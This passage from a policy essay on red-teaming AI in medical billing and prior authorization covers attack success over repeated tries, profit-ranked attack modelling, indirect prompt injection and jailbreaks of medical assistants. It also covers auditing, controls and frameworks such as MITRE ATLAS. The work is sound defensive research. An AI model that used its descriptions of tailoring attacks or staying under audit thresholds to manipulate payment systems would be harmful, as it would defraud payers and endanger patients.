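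Finlayson's *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* describes providers who find better-paying combinations of codes by trial and error. A realistic test gives the attacker as many tries as a provider would have, and the same explanations after each refusal. It should report success rates after the first, third and tenth tries, because a single rate doesn't show how many tries were needed. If approval depends on a threshold, such as the share of a tooth that has decayed, the tester can also submit a series of cases just above it to check whether the payer's monitoring detects the cluster.

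*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a score that accounts for effort by counting a success on the first try as 1 and taking off at most a fifth for extra tries. That discount may suit a general comparison of jailbreaks, but it can be far too small or too large for medical payments. If each extra try costs $20, three of them cost more than the $50 gained from a higher visit level but little compared with the $3,000 a hospital could earn from an operation.

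**Matched approvals and denials.** The tester writes two requests that differ only in whether the patient meets the payer's rule, such as six weeks of physical therapy instead of four. The model should approve the request that meets the rule and refuse the other. Suppose it gets both right in 80 of 100 pairs, approves both requests in 12, refuses both in 7, and reverses the answers in 1. These separate counts are more useful than the overall accuracy of 89.5%, because the 12 pairs show where a provider could profit from exaggeration and the 7 show where honest patients would lose care.

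**Blind review.** To estimate s, the tester mixes 50 outputs that an attack has changed with 450 ordinary ones. Two clinicians should agree on the right answers beforehand. The usual coders or clinicians then review the outputs at their normal speed, without knowing which were changed. If they correct 30 of the 50, no more than 40% of the changed outputs would reach a payer. The tester should also count how many correct outputs the reviewers make wrong.

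### Measuring money and harm

Suppose an attack adds a false complication to 60 of 1,000 pneumonia charts. The hospital's coders remove 36, so 24 reach the payer. At $3,638 each, they cost the payer an extra $87,312 per thousand cases. Auditors with the full charts then catch 15 of the 24. The other nine go undetected, so the survival rate is 37.5%, and the payer never recovers the $32,742 it overpaid for them.

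Another attack raises the billing level of 600 in 1,000 office visits, and the practice's reviewers miss 240 of them. At $50 each, it shifts $12,000. This attack succeeds ten times as often as the first but moves about a seventh as much money.

A tester should report overpayments and underpayments separately. A tool that wrongly adds $50,000 and wrongly omits $50,000 nets to zero, but could still give a hospital an opening for fraud. The tester should also separately count the patients who missed necessary care, had needless treatment or received a false diagnosis. A scale like Lee and colleagues' can separate minor cases from dangerous ones. Converting these counts into dollars would simplify the ranking but hide a judgment about how much each harm is worth, which clinicians and patients should be able to dispute.

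Researchers in other fields already measure attacks in money. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 541 past attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that move digital money automatically, and grades new attacks by their economic impact on copies of the original systems. Across 200 cases, the best AI agent made $57.4 million in simulated profit, at a cost of $2.39 per case. Tests of clinical AI also need to estimate what a reviewer or auditor would do, which these figures avoid because a smart contract pays as soon as the attack works.

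A red team can also instruct its attacking model to seek profit rather than just any wrong answer. *Profit is the Red Team* (2026) did this in four economic games. In one, the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. An attacker that searched for more profitable strategies increased its average gain against all six models tested in that game. A similar attacker in a billing simulation might find that three modest exaggerations earn more than one extreme diagnosis. The simulation would need realistic reviewers and penalties, or the attacker would learn to cheat in ways that would fail in practice.

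### Choosing a control by the term it changes

The table compares four controls. The effects are expectations from the formula, not results from trials.

| Control | Term it changes | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Get records directly from the laboratory, therapist or scanner | Lowers q and s, and raises d | Fails if the source is also dishonest |
| Audit claims at random | Raises d | Costly, and weak if offenders only repay the money |
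| Change what the payer pays for | Lowers G | May also reduce useful care |
| Limit repeated queries | Lowers the chance of eventual success, and raises k | Can block honest corrections |

Direct records would be the best answer to an invented treatment history, which better detection of persuasive language would not expose.

How well random audits deter fraud depends heavily on the penalty. Suppose Medicare has already paid a hospital $3,638 for a false complication. If the hospital only has to return that amount when caught, it comes out ahead on average unless auditors catch virtually every case. If each catch costs the hospital $25,222, auditors need to catch only 14.4% of cases to eliminate the average gain. Auditors who recognize half of the false complications they examine would then have to check about 29% of the stays.

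That is far more auditing than most payers would want to pay for. In their work on ranking health plans, Chang and colleagues cite federal audit spending of $100.7 million for 2023 and an upcoding cost of more than $12 billion a year, so the audit spending was less than 1% of the cost. A payer could aim most audits at the highest-ranked suspects and choose a smaller number at random. The random audits would give an unbiased estimate of how much fraud the ranking misses.

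Changing the payment rule can work without detection, as the calculation for skin substitutes suggested. But few payers can abolish payment by diagnosis, and a new rule creates new things to misreport.

A payer can limit the number of queries to systems it controls, but not to a hospital's own coding tool. In the earlier example of repeated attempts, lowering the limit from ten to three reduces the chance that one succeeds from 94% to 58%. But in prior authorization, a strict limit could also stop a doctor who is trying to supply a missing document. Sending the fourth attempt to an experienced reviewer would be safer than refusing it automatically.

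### Existing frameworks and official guidance

Security teams often start from *ATLAS* (2026), a catalog of methods for attacking AI by the US research nonprofit MITRE. MITRE labels a technique "Realized" if attackers have used it in real incidents and "Demonstrated" if people have shown that it works on realistic systems. It lists changing input data by hand as Realized and indirect prompt injection as Demonstrated. These labels cover every industry, so they do not show that anyone has used either technique to defraud a health insurer.

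*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has added a filter for setting priorities by maturity and now updates the catalog monthly. HCA Healthcare, a large hospital company, was among the contributors. A red team can use the maturity labels to decide whether a technique is practical, then use the payment rule to judge whether it would be worth an attacker's effort.

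A more general taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks by the type of AI, the stage at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Capabilities and knowledge correspond closely to the "Inputs" and "Knowledge" fields in an attacker profile. But NIST defines goals by what happens to the system, such as a loss of integrity or privacy. An invented complication and a vandal's random diagnosis could both be integrity violations, although only the invented complication earns money. NIST also does not recommend how much risk an organization should accept, because this depends on how the AI is used.

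MITRE's separate framework for fraud, F3, adds two stages that its main security framework lacks (Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron, 2026, *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3*). "Positioning" covers preparation after the attacker gains access, and "Monetization" covers turning stolen assets into usable money. These stages resemble the distinction between changing a model's output and getting paid for it. But the partners named in the announcement come mainly from finance, retail and security. Every incident in the framework must also include a digital technique such as phishing or unauthorized access, so a hospital that enters false codes through its own billing account may not fit.

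Official health guidance addresses the incentives more directly, though it is written for compliance officers. In February 2026, the HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) issued voluntary guidance for private Medicare plans and the companies that work with them. Goodwin's *OIG’s Latest Guidance Targets Medicare Advantage Fraud* (2026) calls it "a road map of where the government is looking". Morgan Lewis' *OIG Issues New Industry Compliance Program Guidance for Medicare Advantage* (2026) reports that OIG is suspicious of chart reviews, home assessments and software prompts that raise risk scores. OIG also recommends that plans closely check the diagnoses most prone to miscoding, review their software, and look for trends in denials and appeals.

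JD Supra's *OIG's New Medicare Advantage Program Compliance Guidance* reports that OIG wants plans to use AI to check the data that providers submit. OIG also warns about AI-generated prompts that ask doctors to add diagnoses that patients did not have or that made no difference to their care, according to Parker Poe's *OIG Guidance Warns Physician Practices of Compliance Risks* (2026). A red team can test for such prompts by giving the tool paired charts, with and without a condition, and counting how often it prompts the doctor to add that condition.

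Cybersecurity guidance for hospitals has a different focus. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* (2026) announces a guide that covers corrupted training data, adversarial attacks and models that become less accurate over time. The announcement does not mention payment fraud. A hospital that gives AI security to one department and billing compliance to another could follow both sets of advice and still not test whether its coding tool records complications that patients did not have.

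### Objections to ranking by incentive

A list of threats built from prosecutions will favor schemes that investigators already understand, because it includes only fraud that was detected. The procedure reduces this problem by starting with outputs that affect payment, which a team can list without referring to past cases. A team could also reserve perhaps a fifth of its time for manipulations with no precedent, and use random audits to look for more.

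Surveys can help identify attackers missing from the profiles. In their review of healthcare AI security, Chang and colleagues asked healthcare workers how feasible it would be for different people to alter the data that a medical model reads. Cybercriminals received the highest average rating, 5.18, compared with 4.58 for clinicians and 2.40 for patients. These ratings are opinions, but they differ from the fraud record, in which most offenders already have legitimate access to the billing system. The review also describes patients who might mislead a model to get sick leave, or jailbreak an online medical assistant to influence a prescription, and none of the profiles so far covers them.

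The estimates in the table are rough, and no one should conclude from them that a hidden instruction earns exactly $2,389. They only need to be good enough for a tester to decide what to examine next. More precision won't change that decision if a manipulation is profitable under every plausible estimate. If one term determines whether it is profitable, the tester knows to measure that term. The method fails when people choose narrow ranges to get the ranking they want, so someone outside the team should check the ranges before testing begins.

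Chang and colleagues' method for ranking health plans could not rank these manipulations, because hospitals and drug makers face different payment rules and costs.

**Saboteurs and extortionists do not want reimbursement.** The formula still works for extortion if G is the ransom. Chang and colleagues cite a case in which malware prevented Illinois hospitals from sending claims to Medicaid, which strained their finances. A saboteur may want to hurt a patient or embarrass a government, and testers cannot predict that from payment rules. They should keep a separate list for sabotage, ranked by possible harm and ease of access. They should test any change that could cause a fatal drug dose, even if nobody could profit from it.

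AI changes the cost of attacks, which is the best reason to distrust a ranking built from past cases. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) points out that criminals have usually needed many victims to cover the cost of developing an attack, which left little time to tailor it to each one. Language models can tailor attacks to each victim cheaply.

For the small clinic in an earlier example, a $20,000 method cost more per claim than it could earn. If an AI agent could develop the method for $400, the cost would fall to $20 per claim and the attack could become profitable. A team should therefore recalculate the ranking with k close to zero and see which manipulations move up. Recalculating changes little in the table of six, because most provider costs there are already low. It matters more for attacks that once required an expert, such as altering the pixels of a medical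 image.

A published ranking might help offenders, but they already know much of what it contains. Payment rules are public, and Practice Fusion's sales staff worked out the value of their alert for themselves. Hospital and insurance executives would probably learn more from it, since Finlayson found them generally unaware of adversarial examples.

A red team can publish the method, the payment rule and the size of the possible gain while withholding the wording that worked. Payers should also keep their estimates of d private, including the thresholds that trigger an audit and statistics like the one the Los Angeles hospice owner allegedly manipulated.

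Rankings can also hurt innocent people. Chang and colleagues warn that others could use their method to make unfounded accusations, which some people would be less able than others to answer. They recommend a trial period in which auditors see the ranking but do not act on it. The same precaution makes sense here, because a manipulation's high rank is a reason to test the software and does not show that a hospital using the software has done anything wrong.
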